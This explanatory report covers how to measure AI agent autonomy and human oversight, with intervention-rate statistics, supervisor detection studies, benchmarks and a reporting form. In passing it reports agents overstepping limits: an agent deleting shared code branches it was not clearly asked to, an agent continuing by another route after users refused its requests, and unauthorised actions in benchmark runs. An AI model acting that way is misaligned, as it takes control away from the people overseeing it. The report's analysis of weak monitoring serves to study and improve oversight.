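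Anthropic proposes publishing how much agent activity is monitored, how long review takes and how often the monitors flag something, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Review time matters because an online monitor can prevent an action, whereas an offline one finds it only afterwards. A company that publishes these figures should also say when it changes a monitor's rules, and have people check a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a fall in blocked actions means agents are attempting fewer forbidden actions or the monitor is missing more of them.

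## When few interventions reflect weak supervision

Software monitors and human supervisors block fewer actions when they miss more violations. The number of interventions can therefore fall either because an agent makes fewer mistakes or because its supervisor notices fewer of them.

### Errors caught and errors missed

Let p be the share of an agent's actions that are wrong, d the chance that the supervisor catches a wrong action, and f the chance that she stops a right one. Then

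intervention rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

The first term covers the errors the supervisor catches, and the second covers her needless stops. Suppose two systems each take 10,000 actions, and each system's supervisor stops 0.5% of the correct ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions (p) | 200 (2%) | 400 (4%) |
| Chance of catching a wrong action (d) | 90% | 40% |
| Wrong actions stopped | 180 | 160 |
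| Right actions stopped | 49 | 48 |
| Intervention rate | 2.29% | 2.08% |
| Wrong actions missed | 20 (0.2%) | 240 (2.4%) |

System B makes twice as many errors as System A, and its supervisor misses 12 times as many. System B still looks more autonomous because it has the lower intervention rate.

An evaluator can't calculate an agent's error rate, p, from the intervention rate without knowing d, the share of wrong actions the supervisor stops, and f, the share of correct actions she stops. If f is 0.5%, an intervention rate of about 2% fits an agent that is wrong 1.7% of the time under a supervisor who catches 90% of errors. It also fits an agent that is wrong 10% of the time under a supervisor who catches 15%. If a supervisor stops actions at random, d equals f, and her intervention rate stays the same however often the agent is wrong.

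### Complacency and the Tempe crash

Human-factors researchers use the term "automation complacency" for an operator's poor monitoring of an automated system. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and finds that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Many people who supervise software agents work this way, since people usually delegate a job so they can do something else in the meantime.

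The best-known case comes from self-driving cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

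The operator's last takeover was 19 minutes before the crash, when the system warned her that it was switching itself off. She turned it back on about ten seconds later and didn't intervene again until it was too late to prevent the crash. A count of takeovers, such as California's disengagement reports, would have made nearly all of those 19 minutes look like successful automated driving.

Her employment record looked good too. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never disciplined her and had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. The car had a camera facing the driver's seat, so the company could have checked her attention, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. They usually looked only after someone had reported a possible violation,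 so that number doesn't measure how common phone use was.

Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car in the autumn of 2017. That operator logged events from the passenger seat and could have noticed the pedestrian or the phone. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed a system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Records from such a system are better evidence about supervision than takeover counts, although a person can face the road without paying attention.

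One crash isn't enough to estimate d, and the operator's inattention wasn't the only problem. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking during automated driving. But the NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so d can fall because p has fallen. Suppose System A improves until only 1% of its actions are wrong, and its supervisor relaxes and catches 60% of errors instead of 90%. The intervention rate falls from 2.29% to 1.1%, which seems to confirm the improvement, but uncaught errors double from 0.2% to 0.4% of actions.

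### How well people check agents' actions

Estimates of d for software agents vary widely. The lowest comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 refused it, so d was 13.6%. It was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

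The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, because it was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so the study provides an estimate of d but not of f.

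Claude Code's 97% approval rate for real permission prompts is weaker evidence of weak supervision. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%, so the refusal rate has more than halved. This could be because Claude proposes fewer bad commands, users check less, or more of the prompts are about routine work. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect supervisor would approve 99% of commands if 1% were wrong.

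A steady refusal rate also doesn't show that users are catching dangerous commands. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command and users catch 13.6% of those, dangerous commands account for fewer than one in 200 refusals. If users stopped catching them, the refusal rate would still round to 3%.

Some requests are hard to judge even for a careful reviewer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the final request has no reason to refuse it.

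Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help by having 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. The table shows the study's results for d, f and the median time. The last two columns apply them to a hypothetical agent that is wrong in 2% of its actions.

| What the reviewer sees | d | f | Median time | Intervention rate | Errors missed, as a share of actions |
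|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| The exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 10.9% | 0.9% |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 13.6% | 0.7% |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to earlier steps | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 15.4% | 0.5% |

Replacing the short description with the best interface would cut missed errors by more than half but also raise the intervention rate by about two-thirds. An evaluator who looked only at that rate would conclude that the agent had become less autonomous. Most of the extra interventions would be needless stops that waste people's time, so a firm might still prefer a simpler prompt for low-risk work.

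The study was exploratory, with only 20 people per interface, and the difference in unsafe approvals between the two most detailed interfaces could be due to chance. The study's values for d may also be too high for ordinary use, because people have more reason to be alert when one request in two is unsafe than when one in 50 is.

Most products give reviewers less help than the best interface did. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical approval prompt in production is a one-line raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script looks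 routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they help explain why review fails but not how often.

Asking people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided on every action. Another first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach.

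The standing rules accounted for few of the failures. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in that group, a person had approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically. A firm that counted human events would have recorded a 39% fall and might have credited the agent for it, although the agent behaved identically in both groups.

### The case for selective supervision

A low overall d doesn't always mean bad supervision, because people may save their attention for the decisions that matter most. Claude Code users, for instance, reject plans 13 times as often as commands. A plan determines many later actions, so it deserves more scrutiny than a single command. More experienced users also approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often.

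In a customer story, Anthropic describes an engineer who uses automatic approval for all his own code, often in three or four sessions at once. When he has Claude review a colleague's code, however, he turns it off and checks each comment himself because the work affects other teams. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly considered what could go wrong and whether they could undo an action. But the study warns that people may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, rather than because their trust has grown.

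Selective checking can be effective even when d is low. Suppose an agent takes 900 routine actions, of which nine are wrong, and 100 risky ones, of which ten are wrong. A supervisor ignores the routine actions and catches nine of the ten risky errors, so her d is only 47% (nine of 19). If a routine error costs £10 to put right and a risky one costs £1,000, she prevents £9,000 of the £10,090 in possible losses, or 89%. Evaluators should therefore estimate d separately for serious and minor errors.

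This defence doesn't explain Anthropic's test results, because a selective supervisor should have caught the clearly dangerous command that most testers approved. The rejected plans don't prove careful supervision either, since users may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, and plans may be wrong more often than commands. Selective supervision is plausible, but a firm that relies on it should test whether its own supervisors catch serious errors.

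### Incentives to intervene less and ask less

Managers can make the problem worse by setting targets for intervention rates. Suppose System B's manager tells the supervisor to reduce the rate from 2.08% to 1.5%. Even if she eliminated all 48 needless stops, the rate would still be 1.6%, so with the same agent she can reach the target only by letting more errors through. If she still makes 48 needless stops, she can catch only 102 errors instead of 160. The number missed then rises from 240 to 298, but the lower intervention rate looks like an improvement to the manager.

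A manager can have this effect without setting an explicit target. When Uber moved to one operator per car, it could put more test cars on the road. Anthropic reports that users of automatic mode at firms that adopted it complete about 25% more proposed code changes. The extra output is visible immediately, but the damage from uncaught errors may not appear for months.

People may also refuse less because refusing doesn't seem to work. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several permission requests, but the agent continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the intended limit. If people give up in such cases, the refusal rate falls even though they are losing control.

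Developers face a similar temptation to make agents ask fewer questions. Suppose an agent asks about all 100 choices it is unsure about. Its developer then trains it to guess instead, and it guesses right 80 times. If the supervisor catches 40% of the 20 wrong guesses, human interventions fall from 100 answers to eight corrections, but 12 errors remain in the work.

In one of the incidents behind Anthropic's automatic mode, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent looked up the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Asking which ones to delete would have added one human event and removed the risk of deleting the wrong ones.

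Such a question shouldn't count as a failure, because the agent has recognised that the instructions don't settle the matter. Whether the question is worth the interruption depends on the consequences of a wrong guess. By Firm C's figures, an answer takes three minutes and a repair takes 30, so asking saves time whenever the agent has more than a 10% chance of guessing wrong. This threshold is much lower if the error could be irreversible or might go unnoticed.

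Some questions waste time, and an agent that constantly asks them may lead its users to approve everything. Evaluators can review a sample of questions and record whether the agent already had the information it asked for and whether the answer changed what it did. This would discourage needless questions without rewarding guesses.

### Estimating what supervisors miss

Chan and colleagues note that it is unclear how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI, and they propose that AI companies examine past work to see how effective their oversight was. They consider this the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend to companies, but a company can start with a few smaller checks.

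An evaluator can plant known errors in the stream of work and count how many the supervisor catches. Anthropic's vendor changed only the text of a prompt, so approving it never ran a dangerous command. Suppose System B's supervisor catches 20 of 50 planted errors, so d is 40%. She also caught 160 real errors, so the estimated total is 160 / 0.4 = 400, of which she missed 240. With only 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for d is about 28% to 54%, so she could have missed anywhere from about 140 to 420 real errors.

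Planted errors should be rare, since frequent ones would make the supervisor unusually alert, and they should resemble the agent's real mistakes. Real mistakes are hard to collect. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and the classifier missed 17%. But an employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test could not include mistakes that nobody had noticed.

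Reviewers can afterward check a random sample of the work that nobody corrected for missed errors. System B had 9,792 actions that went ahead. If reviewers examine 500 of them and find 12 errors, or 2.4%, the estimated total is 235, close to the true 240. If they check only 100 and find none, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. To catch problems like the invoice file, reviewers need to see the whole run, because the final action looks harmless by itself.

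**Two independent reviewers.** Later reviewers miss errors too, but comparing two of them gives an estimate of how many. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and ten are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 20 errors. If she finds half of all errors, her 15 imply a total of 30:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors, so about five escaped both. The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If they had found only five errors in common, the estimated total would be 60, and 30 would have escaped both.

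The method assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that one reviewer's chance of finding an error is the same whether or not the other found it, so they must work without seeing each other's notes. Even then, some errors are easier to spot than others, so both reviewers tend to find the same ones. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missed errors too low.

Anthropic's study shows how large this effect can be, because the true number of dangerous commands was known to be 1,053. The testers caught 143, the automatic classifier caught 937, and 137 of these were caught by both. The formula gives a total of about 978, which implies that both missed about 35, but they actually missed 110. The estimate included less than a third of the commands that both missed, even though a person and a program might seem like a good pair of independent reviewers.

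## Comparing intervention rates across systems and deployments

An evaluator can't rank two systems by their raw intervention rates, even after learning how many errors each supervisor missed. The difference between the rates may be due to chance, or one system may have had easier work, wider permissions or a more cautious supervisor.

### How much a count varies by chance

In the month described earlier, people interrupted Firm C's agent 30 times in 100 hours, or 0.30 times an hour. Another month of the same work would probably give a different number. The usual model for this variation is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that interventions happen independently and at a constant average rate. If μ is the expected number of interventions, the probability of exactly k is

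P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The exact 95% confidence interval for μ runs from 20.2 to 42.8. A count of 30 or more would have a 2.5% chance if μ were 20.2, as would a count of 30 or fewer if μ were 42.8. Firm C's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.43 an hour.

More data narrows the interval, but slowly. The margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k of the estimate, where k is the number of interventions, so a 20% margin requires 96 interventions. At its current rate, Firm C would need 320 hours of records to reach that number.

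Zoox's 20 disengagements in 2025 give a 95% interval of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement, and Waymo's 174 give about 17,000 to 22,000. These intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain Zoox's better figure. Differences in routes or in how the companies classified takeovers could still explain it, because the intervals account only for chance.

### What zero events can show

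A count of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the rate is λ and the exposure is E, the probability of no events is e^(−λE). Setting this to 5% gives λE = 3.0, so with 95% confidence the rate is below

3 / E

A system that completes 1,000 tasks without an intervention could still have a true intervention rate as high as three per 1,000, which is the approximate 95% upper confidence limit given by the statistical rule of three.

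Measuring the rate of a rare harm requires a very large amount of exposure. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars must travel without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rule of three gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025 are less than a quarter of it.

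Even this is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, the distance in which 96 deaths would occur. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

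### When interventions cluster

The Poisson interval is too narrow if interventions come in bunches, as they often do. An agent that misunderstands a request may need several corrections in an hour and then none for a week.

Suppose Firm C's 100 hours consisted of 50 two-hour sessions, and all 30 interruptions came in five of them, with six in each. The rate is still 0.30 an hour, but it depends on how many sessions with interruptions occurred that month. An evaluator can allow for this by bootstrapping. This involves drawing 50 sessions at random from the records, with repeats allowed, calculating the rate, and repeating the process thousands of times. Most draws contain between one and nine sessions with interruptions, so the 95% interval is about 0.06 to 0.54 an hour, twice as wide as the Poisson interval.

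Clustering by user has the same effect. If each person does m tasks, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same person, the variance is larger than it would be for independent tasks by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten programmers, 20 tasks each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so the 200 tasks are only as informative as about 42 independent ones.

The rule of three also depends on what counts as an independent observation. If ten users complete 1,000 tasks without intervening, that is good evidence about those ten people, but it is still possible that up to 26% of all users would have intervened. If each system has only one supervisor, an evaluator can't separate the effect of the system from that of the supervisor, however many tasks there are.

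### Adjusting for the task mix

Suppose System A mostly gets easy work and System B mostly gets hard work. System A can then have the lower overall intervention rate even if it needs more help than System B with every kind of task.

| | System A: tasks | System A: tasks with an intervention | System B: tasks | System B: tasks with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 45 (5%) | 200 | 8 (4%) |
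| Hard | 100 | 40 (40%) | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 85 (8.5%) | 1,000 | 248 (24.8%) |

System B's overall rate is almost three times as high, although it did better on both easy and hard tasks. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to standardise, which means applying the same task mix to both systems:

standardised rate = share of easy tasks × easy rate + share of hard tasks × hard rate

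If half the tasks are easy, System A's intervention rate is 22.5% and System B's is 17%. A buyer should calculate the rates for the mix of work it expects to delegate. If 70% of its tasks are easy, the rates are 15.5% for System A and 11.8% for System B.

System B has the lower intervention rate with any mix because it needs help less often on both kinds of task. If it had needed help with 8% of easy tasks instead of 4%, the ranking would depend on the mix, and System A would have the lower rate whenever more than 77% of the work was easy.

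Standardising often makes the result less certain. With equal weights, System B's advantage is 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 10.8 points, mainly because System A did only 100 hard tasks. The raw figures give a more precise estimate, but they wrongly favour System A.

Adjusting for task difficulty also works only as well as the difficulty categories. If a firm sends its hardest tasks to System B because it trusts that system more, sorting tasks into easy and hard won't fully correct for the difference in difficulty. Evaluators should label difficulty before the work starts, since someone who labels it afterwards may call a task hard because it needed an intervention.

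### What else has to match

Several other differences can affect a comparison, and only some of them leave enough evidence in the logs for a later adjustment.

| Factor | How it could differ | Can an evaluator adjust for it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | One count includes approvals and the other only corrections | Yes, if both logs record every human event by type |
| Exposure unit | One rate is per hour and the other per task | Yes, if both logs record hours and tasks |
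| Permissions | One agent must ask before running commands | Partly, by comparing runs with the same settings |
| Supervisor skill | Experts supervise one system and novices the other | Partly, if enough people supervised both |
| Instructions | One supervisor steps in when in doubt and the other only after a clear error | No |
| Interface | One prompt explains an action's consequences and the other shows a raw command | No |
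| Stakes | One system works on live data and the other on a test copy | No |

The last three usually need a controlled trial, because the logs don't show what a supervisor would have done with different instructions, a different interface or higher stakes. Matching deployments by permissions after the fact can also leave a bias, since firms tend to grant broad permissions for work they expect to go well.

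*Habilis-β* (2026), by the company Tommoro Robotics, tested several control models for an hour each on a humanoid robot that packs objects into boxes on a moving conveyor. A person intervened when the robot exceeded a time limit or the operator had to abort the attempt. The company's own model averaged 137.4 seconds between interventions, compared with 94.6 seconds for π0.5, a publicly available model that the company had trained on similar data.

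Those averages imply about 26 and 38 interventions. If both models needed help equally often, a gap at least that large would still occur in about one comparison in six. The difference is clearer per attempt, because the company's model was also faster and made more attempts. It needed 26 interventions in about 150 attempts (17%), while π0.5 needed 38 in about 117 (32%). If the attempts were independent, a gap like that would occur by chance in fewer than one comparison in 100. But the attempts may not have been independent, because the company's rules called for reshuffling the objects after five interventions in a row.

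In simulation, two versions of the company's model ranked differently depending on whether they were compared by time between interventions or by success per attempt. The version trained to move faster went 39.2 seconds between interventions, compared with 72.4 for the slower version, but it succeeded in 78.5% of attempts, compared with 76.8%. The hourly rate is more useful for deciding how many staff should stand by, and the rate per attempt is more useful for judging how reliable the robot is.

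In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a robot could call on a stronger AI model for help. It consulted that model in 30.5% of 200 episodes, but the model took control in only 6.5%. Rates of human intervention could easily show the same roughly fivefold difference, depending on whether they count every consultation or only takeovers.

When an agent decides for itself when to ask a person for help, its developer can change the threshold for asking. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) varied how many failures an agent could have before it asked for help. On a task of making a stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one failure to three cut the human share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%, but the success rate fell sharply at limits above three. On an easier task, making a wooden sword, the agent always succeeded with limits of up to five. *Safe Embodied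 AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot safety, therefore recommends publishing intervention rates with the trouble detector's specification and calibration data.

Comparing trends in intervention rates instead of the rates themselves doesn't solve these problems. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its robot system's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of evaluation, while the rate for a rival system, Sirius, fell by 8.8 points. But ARMADA started from a higher rate, partly because it rewinds the robot after a failure, which takes extra human work. Its larger drop therefore doesn't show which system needed less help at the end.

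### A trial with limited human help

A controlled trial can fix the amount of help in advance and measure what each system achieves with it. For two software agents, it could work like this:

1. Draw tasks at random from the work the firm wants to delegate, and give each agent an identical copy of the files.
2. Set the same permissions for both agents, and give all supervisors the same interface and the same written rule for stepping in.
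3. Assign supervisors to agents at random, and never give anyone the same task twice, because they would remember the solution.
4. Assign each run a random limit on human time, such as 0, 5 or 15 minutes. Reading, answering, correcting and repairing all use up that time.
5. Judge every result with the same tests, without telling the judges which agent produced it.
6. Plot the success rate against the minutes allowed.

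The results might look like this:

| Human minutes allowed per task | System A succeeds | System B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 45% |
| 5 | 55% | 55% |
| 15 | 80% | 60% |

System B is better for work that nobody will supervise, and System A makes better use of a supervisor's time. In this design, a careless supervisor can't make either system look good, because errors she misses lower the success rate.

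*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a related method, "assisted evaluation", but reports no results from it. The agent first works alone. If it falls short of a target success rate, the evaluator adds a user who only approves or rejects actions, then one who also advises, and so on until the agent reaches the target. The help it needed determines its level. In the invented trial, the result would depend heavily on the target. With a 40% target, System B passes without help but System A doesn't. With a 75% target, System A passes with 15 minutes of help and System B never passes. Publishing the whole curve is therefore safer than publishing a level based on one target.

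To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, such a trial needs about 350 runs per system at each time limit. Comparing two systems at three limits would take 2,100 runs and up to 233 hours of supervisors' time.

Giving both systems the same tasks can reduce the number of runs needed, because differences between tasks then affect both equally. *Body and Soul* (2026) used this paired design to test a robot with and without a supervising AI model. Of 200 episodes, 37 succeeded only with the supervisor and 11 only without it, so the supervisor probably helped overall. But in ten of the 37, the supervisor neither reworded the robot's instructions nor took control. Those ten successes may just reflect variation between runs, which is a reason to repeat each task several times. According to the paper, counts of takeovers also don't measure their effect,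 because a takeover usually follows something that has already gone wrong.

### Benchmarks that vary or count help

Few published evaluations resemble this design. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) reviewed tests of AI in data science and found that most cover either assistants that follow a person's instructions or agents that work entirely alone. It recommends assessing the quality of the result together with the amount of human labour.

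One exception, *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), varies how much a person takes part in the same tasks, with an AI model playing the person. The table shows the share of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in 2025, completed.

| The simulated person's part | Coding (115 tasks) | Research (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 13.3% |
| Works with the agent as an equal partner | 52.2% | 66.7% |
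| Volunteers relevant information at a set point | 63.5% | 70.0% |

In research, nearly all the benefit came from having a partner. Across the two fields, moving from partnership to volunteered information made 27 failed tasks succeed but 13 successful ones fail. In research alone, the counts were eight and seven, so the rise from 66.7% to 70% is a net gain of one task. More help can therefore make a result worse, and an average may hide this.

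In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for help when they need it. They removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent could get a fact back by asking a simulated person the right question. These are the results for the database tasks, where an agent passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

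| Model | Passes with all the facts | Passes when it must ask | Missing facts it obtained | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

Tasks were missing an average of 3.8 facts, so these percentages imply that GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per task, Claude Opus 4.6 more than four and Gemini 3.1 Pro about six. Ranking the models by how seldom they asked would put GPT-5.3-Codex first, although it failed almost every task. Asking more isn't always better, since Gemini asked more than Claude and did slightly worse. Trinh and colleagues score agents by the harmonic mean of the last two columns, which is low if an agent either misses most of the gaps or asks many irrelevant questions. Because they designed the tasks to make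 asking necessary, their results don't show how often agents should ask in ordinary work.

Intervention rates also depend on which kinds of help are counted. *Magentic-UI* (2025) tested a Microsoft agent on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The agent completed 30.3% of tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each task, a gain of about 35 tasks. It asked the user for help in only 10% of tasks, or about 16, so the rest of the gain must have come from other help. The user also commented on the agent's plans and, in 18% of tasks, supplied the final answer when the agent gave none. Counting only requests for help would have missed most of what the user contributed.

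*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025), which comes closest to setting a budget for help, describes an agent trained to decide when to call on a stronger model or a search procedure. With an average of 0.5 calls to the search procedure per task, the agent matched the success rate of a simpler method that used 2.5. It is much more informative to compare how much help systems use at the same success rate, as here, or their success rates with the same amount of help, than to compare help alone.

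The helpers in all these tests were AI models or other software, so the results show how well agents use help, not how much work they would give a person. A simulated user doesn't get bored or approve things out of habit. The tests also counted steps, questions, requests or calls, not time. In the *HAS-Bench* experiments, GPT-4.1 was one of the agents tested, but it also played the user and judged the results, which may have favoured it over other companies' models.

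### Success and harm beside the rate

An agent can keep its intervention rate low by finishing too early. When Wu and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 work on research tasks with a simulated partner, the partner accounted for only 10.9% of the steps, the smallest share for any model in any field. The agent delivered a proposal for most of the 30 tasks, but none was good enough to pass. With GPT-4.1, the partner accounted for 19.9% of the steps, and the agent passed two-thirds of the same tasks. Judged only by the partner's share of the steps, Claude Sonnet 4 would look about twice as independent as GPT-4.1.

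A high intervention rate doesn't guarantee success either. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had a human share of 41.4% on coding tasks and passed 1.7% of them, the same as without a partner.

Task success can also hide harm, because an agent might complete a task by deleting a file it had no permission to touch. In 35 of the *HAS-Bench* tasks, some actions required a person's authorisation. Adding a partner raised the share of runs without an unauthorised action by an average of 26.9 percentage points across five models. Part of this gain is built into the test, because an agent working alone had nobody to ask. Even so, the runs with no human involvement, which would rank first on any intervention rate, were clearly less safe.

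Measuring the rate of serious harm takes far more data than measuring the success rate. If a trial of 500 runs contains no serious incident, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of six incidents per 1,000 runs. That rate may be acceptable for an agent that formats reports, but not for one that can delete customers' records.

The success rate and the intervention rate should also come from the same runs. *UniIntervene* (2026) compared its method for training robots with an earlier one, HiL-SERL, on five physical tasks, using the same robot and the same device for human control. It reports 57% less human intervention and an 8.6% higher average success rate. However, it measured intervention during training and success afterward, over 20 attempts per task. The results show that the method took less human effort to train a robot that succeeded more often, but not how often a person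 would have to help that robot in deployment.

### When no fair comparison is possible

Sometimes a system can't work alone for long enough to have a meaningful intervention rate. *BEE* (2026) compared ways of training robots with human corrections, giving each method the same amount of robot data. With two of them, HIL-SERL and SiLRI, the operator had to stay in control for almost the entire episode. An intervention rate for these methods would mostly describe how the operator controlled the robot. The more useful finding is that neither method was ready to run unattended with that amount of data. HIL-SERL did work in *UniIntervene*'s tests, which used it as a baseline.

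A comparison is also impossible if the systems have no kind of task in common. Suppose one agent only monitors training runs and another only designs experiments. Standardising would require the monitoring agent's intervention rate on experiment design, which nobody has measured. Each rate can still be useful to the people who supervise that agent, but the two agents can't be ranked by reweighting their rates.

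California's disengagement reports left out miles by road type and routine takeovers. Nobody can reconstruct that data, so the reports can't show whether Zoox's or Waymo's cars needed less help in 2025.

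## Reporting autonomy and using the figures in rules

A firm that publishes an autonomy figure can avoid gaps like those in California's disengagement reports by filling in a one-page standard form when it takes the measurement.

### A one-page form

Here is the form for Firm C's coding agent, using the counts from the month with approval prompts. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Firm C's entry |
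|---|---|
| Unit | The agent as Firm C deploys it, not the model or the vendor's product |
| Version and date | Version 4.2, with the same language model throughout, 1–31 October |
| Operating conditions | Maintenance of the firm's billing software, on test servers without customer data |
| Permissions | Reads and edits files freely, but a person must approve commands that install, delete or send anything |
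| Scale and rubric | Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five levels, with written examples. Of 100 randomly chosen tasks, 30 were at level 3 and 70 at level 4 |
| Raters and agreement | Two programmers who didn't build the agent. They agreed on 86 tasks before discussion (kappa 0.66) |
| Counting rule | Refusals, interruptions, takeovers, restarts and repairs within 14 days: 62. Listed separately: 588 approvals and 40 answers |
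| Exposure | 200 tasks, 4,000 actions and 100 hours of running time |
| Task mix | Labelled before the work began: 150 easy tasks with 24 interventions, and 50 hard tasks with 38 |
| Supervisor detection | Supervisors refused 13 of 20 planted dangerous commands (65%, with a 95% interval of 41% to 85%). The other counts leave these out |
| Outcomes | 184 tasks passed the firm's tests, 148 of them without an intervention. Reviewers checked 500 actions and found none outside the agent's permissions |
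| Checked by | Another team at Firm C recounted 40 tasks. Nobody outside the firm checked anything |

Suppose the agent's vendor wants to use these results in its advertising. The form would block several tempting claims.

| Claim | What the form shows |
|---|---|
| "A level 4 agent" | Three tasks in ten were at level 3 |
| "Supervisors approve 98% of its commands, so it's safe" | Supervisors also approved seven of the 20 planted dangerous commands |
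| "Ready to work unsupervised" | All the figures come from supervised work on test servers |
| "Never exceeds its permissions" | With none found in 500 actions, up to 24 of the 4,000 could still have done so |
| "Independently verified" | Only Firm C checked the figures |

The task mix also helps readers judge claims about progress. Firm C had 0.16 interventions per easy task and 0.76 per hard one. If the share of easy tasks rises from 75% to 95% in November, the overall rate will fall from 0.31 to 0.19 per task even if the agent hasn't changed. If the forms for both months don't give the mix, the vendor could call that a 39% improvement.

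### Levels without a scale in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". An introductory passage explains that such systems have some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. The Act doesn't say how many levels there are or how to tell them apart. This hardly matters for the definition, because a system needs only some autonomy to qualify. California law similarly defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", according to a California Assembly analysis.

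The missing scale matters more in the Act's criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses systemic risk. These criteria include the model's "level of autonomy". The Act puts it under benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, next to the tools the model can use, so it seems to treat autonomy as a kind of capability. But Firms A and B give the same model very different amounts of autonomy, so one level can't describe both deployments.

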